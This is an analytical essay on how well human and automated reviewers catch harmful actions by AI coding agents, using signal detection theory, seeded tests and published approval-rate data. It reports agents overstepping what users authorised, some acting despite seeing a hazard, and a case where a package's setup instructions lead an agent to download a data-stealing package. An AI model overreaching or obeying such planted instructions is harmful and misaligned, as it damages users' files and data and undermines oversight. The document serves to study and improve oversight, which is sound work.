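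Most of the fall in harmful approvals came from giving people more information. The best test of the Ledger's layout is the comparison with the chronological log, which contained the same facts. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the Ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the layout may have made no difference. It gave no visible benefit for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with each interface.

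Even the rise in d′ from the first interface to the last is less certain than the fall in harmful approvals. A rough calculation that treats all decisions as independent puts the rise between zero and 1.1, and the fall at about 19 to 43 points. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made 12 of the decisions. The experiment gives good evidence that people stopped more harmful actions with the Ledger than with the conventional prompt, but weaker evidence that they were better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

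The participants also saw only correct statements about what each action would do, whereas in a real product software has to work these out. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately and found that it detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. That corresponds to a d′ of about 3, well above that of any group of people in the study, although the monitor faced different cases and had complete records of what the agent had done.

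### The best criterion in the running example

Reviewers with the conventional prompt caught 45% of harmful actions and rejected 8.3% of harmless ones. With a base rate of 1% and the costs in the running example, a reviewer with those rates is worth $18.85 per request, while one with the Ledger rates is worth $33.11. But the conventional-prompt reviewer could gain nearly as much by rejecting more actions, without any new information.

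The best likelihood-ratio cutoff at this base rate is 99 × 20/5,000, or about 0.40. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.26 who uses this cutoff rejects about 54% of harmless actions to catch 91% of harmful ones. The table shows the best criterion for both levels of sensitivity at two base rates.

| | d′ = 1.26, p = 1% | d′ = 1.26, p = 0.1% | d′ = 1.77, p = 1% | d′ = 1.77, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best likelihood-ratio cutoff | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
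| False-rejection rate, f | 54% | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Catch rate, h | 91% | 32% | 92% | 54% |
| **Value of one review, V** | **$32.94** | **−$1.24** | **$36.95** | **−$0.24** |

At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer using the conventional prompt gains about $14 per request by moving the criterion to the right place. Raising d′ from 1.26 to 1.77 then adds only about $4. Someone who compared the two interfaces at the rates in the study would credit the Ledger with a $14 improvement, but the reviewer could have achieved most of it with the conventional prompt by moving the criterion.

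A developer probably wouldn't accept an approval step that blocked more than half of the agent's harmless requests. A figure of $20 per wrong rejection understates the cost of blocking that many, as it does for a blanket ban. At $100 per wrong rejection, the same reviewer's best false-rejection rate drops to about 12%, and the catch rate drops to about 53%.

At a base rate of 0.1%, the reviewer should approve much more readily. The best criterion rejects only about 4% of harmless actions but lets through 68% of harmful ones. Each review prevents $1.59 of expected loss and causes 83 cents in losses from wrong rejections, so its net benefit is 76 cents, less than the $2 it costs. Even with the best criterion, then, this reviewer can't make the approval step worthwhile at that base rate. The step breaks even at a base rate of about 0.16%.

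The result depends on how long a review takes. At $60 an hour, 76 cents buys about 45 seconds. The people with the conventional prompt usually decided in about 16 seconds, which would cost 27 cents. Reviews that quick would still be worth their cost at a base rate of 0.1%, if the reviewer stayed as good at recognizing harmful actions after seeing hundreds of harmless ones.

Using the wrong criterion for rejecting actions can cost more than having a slightly weaker reviewer. A reviewer who learned to reject 54% of harmless actions when 1% of all actions were harmful, and kept doing so after that share fell to 0.1%, would lose $8.28 on every request.

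### When looking cannot change the decision

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of someone who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive to work. If they would drive in any weather, they would have no reason to look. Likewise, a review has no value when nothing the reviewer could see would change the decision.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss from using a signal in the best way. This value can't be negative, because a person can always ignore the signal. If ignoring it is always the best choice, the value is zero. A review uses resources, c, whether or not its signal is useful, so a check with no information value has a net value of −c.

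The earlier example of a command that deletes a job by its number is a case of this. The number looks the same whoever owns the job, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and reading the prompt doesn't help. The developer should approve all such requests if 0.1% of them are harmful, and reject them all if 1% are.

A check can be worthless even if it gives the reviewer some information. Suppose the most suspicious prompt the reviewer ever sees is three times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. If 0.1% of all actions are harmful, seeing that prompt raises the chance of harm to about 0.3%. That is still below the 0.40% at which rejecting becomes worthwhile, so the reviewer should approve even this action.

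Under the normal model, some very rare impression will always be strong enough to change the decision, so the value never falls to zero unless d′ is 0, but it can come close. At a base rate of 0.1%, the 13.6% reviewer could be worth at most 11 cents per request before the cost of the review.

At a base rate of 1%, the same reviewer would do best by rejecting 79% of harmless actions, which would make each review worth $29.56. Blocking everything would save slightly more, $30.20 per request, at the same $20 rejection cost.

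### Where the normal model may fail

The formula for d′ uses only one catch rate and one false-rejection rate. To predict those rates at another criterion, we have to assume the shape of the two curves, and harmful agent actions may not form a single bell curve. Some, such as deleting a folder of backups, look dangerous to almost anyone, while others look exactly like ordinary work.

Suppose half of all harmful actions look identical to harmless ones. The conventional-prompt reviewer would reject 8.3% of that half, and would need to catch about 82% of the other half to reach the measured catch rate of 45%. This description fits the original measurements as well as the normal model does. If the reviewer then became suspicious enough to reject 54% of harmless actions, the reviewer would also catch 54% of the harmful actions that look harmless, and about 77% of harmful actions overall, compared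 with the 91% that the normal model predicts. A review would be worth $25.62 instead of $32.94, and blocking everything would be better.

The two curves may also have different spreads, perhaps because there are more ways for an action to be harmful than to be routine. In that case, d′ changes with the criterion even when the reviewer's ability does not. Asking reviewers to rate how suspicious each action looks, instead of approving or rejecting it, would help reveal a difference in spread. Each point on the rating scale can serve as a separate criterion, which gives several pairs of h and f to compare with the curves.

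Another difficulty is that the theory treats every action as either signal or noise, which Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, identify as a basic assumption of the standard version. Agent actions vary in how harmful they are. Sending a colleague slightly too much data and publishing a customer database both count as harmful, but a reviewer who catches only the second prevents most of the loss. One workaround is to calculate a separate cutoff for each type of action, using that type's own L.

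The theory also assumes that reviewers passively receive an impression of the action, but in practice they can investigate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Telling them to be more suspicious might not have helped, because the tests they chose made the defective work look fine.

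## Measuring how often reviewers miss harmful actions

The value of a review depends heavily on the catch rate, h, but a team can't calculate h from its own records. When a reviewer approves a harmful action, the log records it like any other approval. The team discovers some of these mistakes later, when a file goes missing or a customer complains, but it can't count the rest.

A seeded test avoids this problem. Someone places a known harmful request among real ones and records whether the reviewer rejects it. After enough tests, the share of seeded requests that reviewers reject is a usable estimate of h.

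### Choosing the seeds

The team first has to decide which actions count as harmful. These shouldn't be limited to permission violations, because software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying inside the workspace they were allowed to use. For each seeded action, the team should write down the user's instructions, the fact that makes the action harmful, and why an informed user would have stopped it.

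Seeds should also resemble the agent's real mistakes, which often fit the task. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) replayed real incidents with five models. In 94 of the 118 harmful sessions with a known cause, either the task asked for the harmful step or the agent never saw the hazard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, had seen the hazard and acted anyway in nearly half of its sessions. Because the mix of causes varies between models, a team should draw its seeds from the history of the agent it uses.

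Agents tend to make their first mistake well before the step that does the damage. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs back to their first error, which typically came 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure appeared. A realistic seed should therefore carry the original mistake into the agent's log and its description of the command.

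Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives an example that would make a good seed. A package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, and the download command fetches a second, malicious package that steals data. The reviewer sees an ordinary setup step. Seeds like this have to count toward h if such actions occur in practice, even though nobody could catch them from the prompt alone. Reporting them separately as well helps the team decide whether to fix the prompt or the reviewer.

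The test also needs harmless requests that look alarming. The 125 labeled actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) include 12 of these, such as `rm -rf node_modules`, which deletes packages that developers can download again. Without them, a reviewer could score well by rejecting anything that contains `rm`.

### Placing them and recording the answers

Reviewers who often see harmful requests learn to look for them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. The group that approved each action separately rejected about 60% of those seven. All participants had judged some example actions beforehand, which may have put them on guard. A developer who sees one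 harmful request in a hundred, without first judging examples, could do much worse.

It's therefore better to spread seeded harmful actions thinly over many sessions, at random positions, than to pack them into a few. Reviewers shouldn't know what the test is measuring. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), for example, did not tell the 22 people who watched an agent use websites that the study was about manipulative page designs. The software must also block every seeded action, even if a reviewer approves it.

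The team should record the reason for each rejection. A person who rejects a dangerous upload because the file name looks untidy was lucky and probably won't catch the next one. Chen and colleagues, who used language models as reviewers, separately counted the rejections that named the requirement the recommendation had violated.

The team also needs the false-rejection rate, f, which is easier to measure because harmless requests are plentiful. When harm is rare, an expert can estimate f closely by checking only the rejected requests. With 6,000 harmless requests and a false-rejection rate of 3%, the 95% interval extends less than half a percentage point on either side.

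### How many seeds a test needs

Suppose reviewers reject k of n seeds. The estimated catch rate is h = k/n, and the usual 95% interval around it is

h ± 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

Setting the second term equal to the margin we want, e, and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × h(1 − h)/e²

For a catch rate of 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16/0.01, or about 60 seeds. A margin of five points requires four times as many, about 246.

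This interval is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a reviewer rejects all 60 seeds, the interval has zero width, even though 60 catches don't prove the reviewer perfect. Wilson's interval avoids this problem and is available in most statistics packages. When a reviewer catches all n seeds, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A reviewer who catches 60 out of 60 could still miss 5% of harmful actions, and ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 catches without a miss.

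If 1% of requests are harmful, a team that plants 60 seeds at that rate needs about 6,000 requests. A developer who answers 60 prompts a day would take 100 working days to get through them, so most teams would have to divide the seeds among several developers. But answers from the same person tend to be similar, so two of them give the team less information than answers from two people. If 20 developers review about three seeds each, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the team needs 1.4 times as many seeds, or about 86.

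These methods estimate a single average catch rate for the mix of harms in the seeds. If one type of harm makes up 5% of harmful actions, a representative set of 60 seeds contains only three examples. A reviewer who rejects all three could still have a catch rate as low as 37% for that type. Measuring the catch rate for each of five types to within ten percentage points takes about 300 seeds in total.

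When a rare type of harmful action, such as deleting a production database, is also the most damaging, the team should include it in more test sessions than its real frequency would call for and report its result separately. Any overall average should then weight each type by how often it occurs in real use.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large seeded test. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing dangerous because only the displayed text had changed.

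Only 143 testers rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% Wilson interval: 11.6% to 15.8%). Across that interval, one human review in the running example is worth between $3.23 and $5.30 at a base rate of 1%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Luck in the choice of testers therefore can't explain such a low rate. But the interval accounts only for that luck, so the result might not hold for other commands, other projects or people with more to lose.

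The catch rate may have been lowered because testers in somebody else's project had little reason to care if a database was lost, and may not have known the code well enough to notice that a command was out of place. On the other hand, knowing about the evaluation probably made them more careful, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than the ordinary-looking ones in real incidents. We can't tell from the experiment which of these effects was strongest. A developer guarding their own production database may do much better than 13.6%, but assuming a rate of 60% or 80% would require a measurement to support it.

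Each tester got only one seed, so nobody could learn from one dangerous command to expect another. But this also means we can't tell whether every tester had about a 14% chance of noticing, or whether a careful minority notices nearly every time. If it's mostly a careful minority, choosing reviewers well would solve much of the problem.

Anthropic published no false-rejection rate for the testers. The running example uses 3% for this reviewer, which matches the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary work. That share comes from different people and includes both harmful and harmless requests. If the testers actually rejected 10% of harmless commands, their d′ would be only 0.18 instead of 0.78, meaning they could barely distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones.

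Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. It reported the experiment when it announced that it was turning on its automated reviewer by default, and it didn't list the commands or the tasks. The participants are professional testers in the text of the announcement but developers in a chart caption that Willison reproduces. A vendor recorded the decisions, and there's no particular reason to doubt the count of 143. But Anthropic designed the automated reviewer to block destructive and irreversible actions, so it should do best on clearly dangerous commands. Human and automated reviewers might perform more similarly on actions whose harm depends on something only the developer knows.

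### Why rejections fell as sessions went on

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. In the running example, a review is worth $5.91 at the higher rate and loses 9 cents at the lower one. If only 100 testers saw the dangerous command that late, five rejections would give a confidence interval of about 2% to 11%, well below 17%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop unless the late group was very small.

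It's harder to say that the 50 prompts caused the drop, because each tester saw only one seed and the comparison is therefore between different people. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts quickly, but those who read everything may finish the session before the fiftieth. The late group could then contain more careless testers, and the rate would fall even if nobody's attention had changed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the seeds' positions at random. Even random positions would leave this problem unless the analysis accounted for testers who never reached their seed.

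If individual testers did get worse, they may have become tired or fallen into a habit of approving. They may also have reasonably concluded that a request following 50 harmless ones was probably harmless too. That inference would raise the criterion and leave d′ unchanged, whereas inattention would lower d′. To tell these apart, researchers need the false-rejection rate at each stage of the session and several seeds per person, so that they can compare each reviewer's late answers with their early ones.

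A team designing its own test can account for the drop without knowing its cause by spreading seeds across the day. If it placed them all in the first few minutes, it could measure a rate of 17% and never learn that the rate later fell to 5%.

### The comparison from real sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

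At that severity or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions under the automated reviewer. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested. Unlike the experiment's data, these data come from people's own projects, but they have serious weaknesses as a comparison of reviewers.

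The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and the gap could come entirely from how sessions were selected for flagging. Suppose the two modes had the same number of sessions, with serious harm in ten sessions of each. The pipeline flags all of these, along with 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless automated ones, perhaps because it also picks up attempts that the automated reviewer blocked. Harm then appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones, although the two modes are equally safe. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that manual approval was more than twice as likely to result in such harm, but these figures cannot establish that.

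Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may never have reached a person, because nearly half of active command-line users had saved a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

If the model grading the sessions misjudges the same situations as the automated reviewer, it would also accept actions that the reviewer wrongly took to be authorized. The analysis would then undercount harm in the automated sessions. Having people grade a sample of sessions, without knowing which mode produced each one, would help to settle whether this happens.

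### Thirty-six people who were sure the code was fine

*Looks Fine to Me* examined how people miss errors by having 36 participants each use a coding agent to write six Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing over the work.

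They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%), and in four more they recognized the defect but failed to repair it. A reviewer at an approval step only has to reject, so the comparable catch rate is 32 of 71, or about 45%.

Participants didn't fix the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' stated confidence would therefore be a poor way to choose which approvals to check again. Time was a better guide, since people spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though part of that gap is the time it takes to repair code.

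Participants usually did some checking of their own, relying on the supplied checks alone in only six of the 71 tasks. In 23, they did a generic check, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to review its own work. In five, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it, and in another five they investigated a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. For example, one function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's total. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would produce a wrong balance and expose the defect, but a canceled charge would not.

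The study also shows how testing can change the reviewer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how they had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came right after a visible failure but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so this difference may not be real. Still, a team that tells reviewers about each seed they missed should expect them to be more alert when it tests them with later seeds.

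These were short exercises with little at stake, and they involved finished code instead of a pending action. One task in three contained a silent defect, which is far more than a developer normally encounters.

### How measurements go wrong

Testing reviewers only with seeds that look dangerous inflates the catch rate, because many real harmful actions look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. In one, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that can execute anything the script contains. Suppose a team tests only alarming commands and measures a catch rate of 80%. If half of its real harmful actions look routine, and reviewers catch 10% of those, the true catch rate is 45%.

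Disputed labels can distort the result in the other direction. Experts often agree about what a tool can do. Three people who labeled 120 tools for Yan by the types of action the tools allowed reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. It is harder to judge whether a particular user would have wanted an action, and the answer may depend on facts that only the user has. If a reviewer rejects 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, and a tenth of the seeds are really harmless, the measured catch rate will be 72.5% instead of 80%.

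The error is much larger when a team labels a sample of real requests instead of writing seeds. If 1% of requests are harmful, an expert who finds all of them but also mislabels 1% of the harmless ones will produce a "harmful" group that is about half harmless. The same reviewer then appears to catch only 43% of harmful requests. Two experts should label each case independently before the test, and the team should report the cases they disagree on separately.

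Pooling different kinds of actions into one rate hides important differences between them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 75% of participants fixed the refund defect, but only 8% fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes into one booking. The overall rate was 39%, with an interval of about 29% to 51% if all 71 results are treated as independent. If we instead treat the six defects as a small sample of all the defects an agent might produce, a rough calculation gives a wider interval of 15% to 64%. Recruiting more participants would barely narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from having only six defects.

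A pooled catch rate can also badly overstate the money saved. The loss prevented per request is the sum over the types of harm:

p₁h₁L₁ + p₂h₂L₂ + …

Suppose half of all harmful actions cost $500 each and reviewers catch 75% of them, while the other half cost $9,500 each and reviewers catch 8%. The average loss is $5,000, as in the running example, and the overall catch rate is 41.5%. If 1% of requests are harmful, multiplying these figures gives an estimated $20.75 of prevented loss per request. Calculating the two types separately and adding the results gives $5.68, because reviewers mostly catch the less costly actions.

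## What a near-universal approval rate shows

A seeded test takes planning and thousands of requests, but the approval rate is free because the software logs every decision. It depends on the base rate and on both of the reviewer's error rates:

approval rate = 1 − [ph + (1 − p)f]

An approval rate depends only on the share of requests that the reviewer rejects, rightly or wrongly. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 3% of them were harmful. Someone who read nothing and rejected 3% of requests at random would also approve 97%, however many were harmful.

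### What the rate leaves open

Suppose a team knows that 1% of its requests are harmful, and its reviewers approve 97% of all requests. The reviewers must be rejecting 2.0% of harmless requests if they catch every harmful one, and 3.0% if they catch none. The approval rate therefore gives a good estimate of the false-rejection rate, but the catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the running example, a review is worth $47.60 if the catch rate is 100% and loses $2.60 if it is 0%. Logging another million decisions would make the 97% figure more exact but wouldn't narrow the range of possible catch rates.

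A team that watches only its approval rate could also miss a serious decline in its reviewers' catch rate. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, the approval rate would rise by just 0.3 percentage points. Blocking slightly fewer harmless commands would produce the same rise.

The rate is more informative when harmful actions outnumber rejections, because reviewers can't catch more harmful actions than they reject in total:

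h ≤ (1 − approval rate)/p

If 10% of requests are harmful and reviewers approve 97% of all requests, they catch at most 30% of the harmful ones. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested an automated reviewer on 50 real agent sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 actions in those sessions, they marked 291 that went beyond what the user had already authorized, such as deleting a folder in a different project. When they replayed the sessions through Claude Code's auto mode, it approved 99.5% of the actions and denied seven. It could have caught at most 2.4% of the marked actions, and it caught six, or 2.1%. Many of the marked actions may have been fine with the user, so 2.1% isn't a catch rate for harmful actions.

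An automated reviewer can approve nearly everything and still be good at its job. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received from real work inside OpenAI. It denied 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent overreached. If it denies harmful requests in real work at the same rate, at most about 1% of real requests can be harmful. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the approval rate.

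### How much one approval tells us

An action approved by the reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions is only slightly less likely to be harmful than an unreviewed one. This reviewer approves the other 86.4% of harmful actions and, with a false-rejection rate of 3%, approves 97% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of an approval is therefore 0.864/0.97, or 0.89, meaning that approvals are 0.89 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones.

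At a base rate of 1%, the odds of harm before review are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 0.89 gives 0.89 to 99, a probability of about 0.89%. The expected loss from the action falls from $50 to about $45.

The 3% false-rejection rate is an assumption, but it hardly affects the result. For any rate between 0% and 10%, the chance of harm after an approval is between 0.87% and 0.96%.

Information theory puts the reviewer's whole contribution, from approvals and rejections together, into one number. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, as with a coin toss. There is much less to learn about whether an action is harmful, because anyone who guesses "harmless" will be right 99% of the time. The uncertainty before the review is

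H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = 0.0808 bits

After an approval, the chance of harm is 0.89%, and the same formula gives a remaining uncertainty of 0.0735 bits. After a rejection, the chance of harm is 4.4%, and the uncertainty is higher, at 0.2594 bits, because "harmless" is a less safe guess. Since 96.9% of decisions are approvals, the average uncertainty after a decision is 0.0793 bits. A decision therefore provides about 0.0015 bits of information on average, less than 2% of what a perfect reviewer would provide.

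The table adds the other reviewers from the running example and one who rejects 3% of requests at random, all at a base rate of 1%.

| | Perfect reviewer | 60% reviewer | 13.6% reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 99.0% | 94.5% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Chance of harm after an approval | 0% | 0.42% | 0.89% | 1.00% |
| Chance of harm after a rejection | 100% | 10.8% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
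| Information per decision | 0.081 bits | 0.016 bits | 0.0015 bits | 0 bits |

The 13.6% reviewer and the random reviewer have almost the same approval rate. A manager who took frequent rejections as a sign of careful review would rank the perfect reviewer last, because that reviewer rejects actions least often.

### What companies' records show

In an earlier account, from March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code prompts. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts users rejected fell from 7% to 3% in five months. But Anthropic didn't explain in either account how it counted, and the rejection rate can change because different requests reach users, even if users' judgment stays the same.

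Saved rules are one reason for this. Suppose a developer rejects 30 of 1,000 requests, then saves rules that cover 500 of the requests they would have approved. They now reject 30 of the remaining 500, and their approval rate drops from 97% to 94%. Other things being equal, the spread of such rules should have lowered the published rate.

Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had a saved rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python to run anything, which is nearly the same permission. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning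 with `python`.

Many users turn off the prompts. In the August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 97% approval rate excludes every action that ran this way.

An approval rate also depends on which actions are counted. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. It therefore approved 99.0% of the actions it reviewed, while 99.93% of all the actions went ahead. A company could publish either figure for the same decisions.

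Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.

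These figures don't establish that people change as they gain experience. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so someone had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred fewer prompts from the beginning.

### Habit, trust or monitoring

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. As further evidence, it reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Since users do say no to the agent, politeness or reluctance to press the reject button doesn't fully explain why they reject only 3% of prompts.

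But an attentive user could easily reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands. A plan is a draft, and users can reject it because they would prefer a different approach. Unsuitable plans are probably much more common than harmful commands. Once the user has corrected the plan, the commands that follow should also contain fewer surprises. Even at a 3% rejection rate, a developer who answers 60 prompts a day rejects about two of them.

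Whether a 97% approval rate is too high depends on the base rate of requests that should be rejected, which Anthropic doesn't report. At a base rate of 0.1%, the reviewer with a d′ of 1.26 from the study of approval prompts would do best to approve about 96% of requests, close to what users do. At 1%, the same reviewer would do best to approve only about 46%, or about 88% if a wrong rejection costs $100.

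Some of Anthropic's other data support the view that users have good reason to trust the agent. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. On the company's public API, only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. However, a model judged both success and reversibility, and an agent can complete more tasks without becoming less likely to delete the wrong database.

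Anthropic's third explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. This would explain why both automatic approval and interruptions increase with experience. But the company acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. New users started with manual approval because it was the default at the time.

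The switch to automatic approval is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions, based on a rough calculation. If each way of working has its own fixed interruption rate, and sessions of both kinds contain the same number of turns, moving from 20% to 40% automatic approval would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns only if users interrupted 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in manual ones. Anthropic doesn't publish the two rates separately, so a gap this large is possible, but harder tasks or differences between users probably account for some of the increase.

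Users also interrupt mostly for reasons unrelated to harm. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions into groups. In the largest group, with 32% of the total, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when users already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but a rising interruption rate doesn't show that users are catching a larger share of harmful actions.

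Monitoring also can't replace approval for every kind of action. A user who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it.

### What users say about their approvals

Users' accounts suggest that each of the three explanations applies to some people. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests and let them choose several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" after many similar requests.

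In the same survey, about 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. If they do, reviewers could be deciding carefully on the few requests that matter even when the overall approval rate is high. But some stop doing this under pressure. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and not reading anything.

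These answers probably overstate how careful the respondents are. In the same sample, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, far more than said they read the requests carefully. Li and colleagues got less favorable answers when they questioned 16 agent users before an experiment. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they use "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. With a sample this small, the true share of careful readers among such users could be anywhere from about 7% to 43%.

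People may also ask for control and then not use it. In Yan's experiment, one group could write standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked. They may have misread the requests or considered the extra actions acceptable. The number of requests can't explain the approvals, because the group saw an average of only 10.9 prompts in the simulated day.

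For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against software that learns what to allow from past approvals. If a person approved 50 commands because a deadline was close, the software would treat those rushed approvals as the person's preferences.

Damage can follow when people stop reviewing an agent's actions. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 public reports of damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Nobody knows how many sessions ran on automatic approval without incident, so we can't estimate from these reports how much it raises the risk.

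### Earlier experiments on permission prompts and warnings

Security researchers found the same problem with app permissions long before coding agents existed. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the screens that used to list an Android app's permissions before installation in *Android Permissions*. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Most users had therefore accepted permissions without considering them, so it would have been a mistake to count installations as informed consent.

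Browser warnings produced very different results. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million security warnings shown to real users, using Firefox and Chrome records. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a website's encryption certificate, the share was a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

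So people don't dismiss every security message by reflex. The gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings suggests that design matters, although their users and warning details also differed. Like approval rates, these figures don't show how many decisions were right. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites with a configuration error, where continuing can be sensible.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tested habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly. The researchers tracked the brain activity and eye movements of people viewing security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, participants saw permission warnings when they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the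 warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

That comparison helps separate habit from justified trust. Changing a warning's appearance doesn't change how safe the app is, so if people had ignored the standard warnings only because they had learned that the apps were safe, a new design should have made little difference. At least some of the decline must therefore have come from habit. But installing an app is a simpler decision than judging a shell command, so the effect could be larger or smaller for agent prompts.

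### Tests that could separate the explanations

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a framework for documenting how agents behave, warns that an agent has more autonomy than its policy states if human approvals are a formality. To check whether they are, it recommends recording how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also recommends testing reviewers with planted proposals that are materially wrong.

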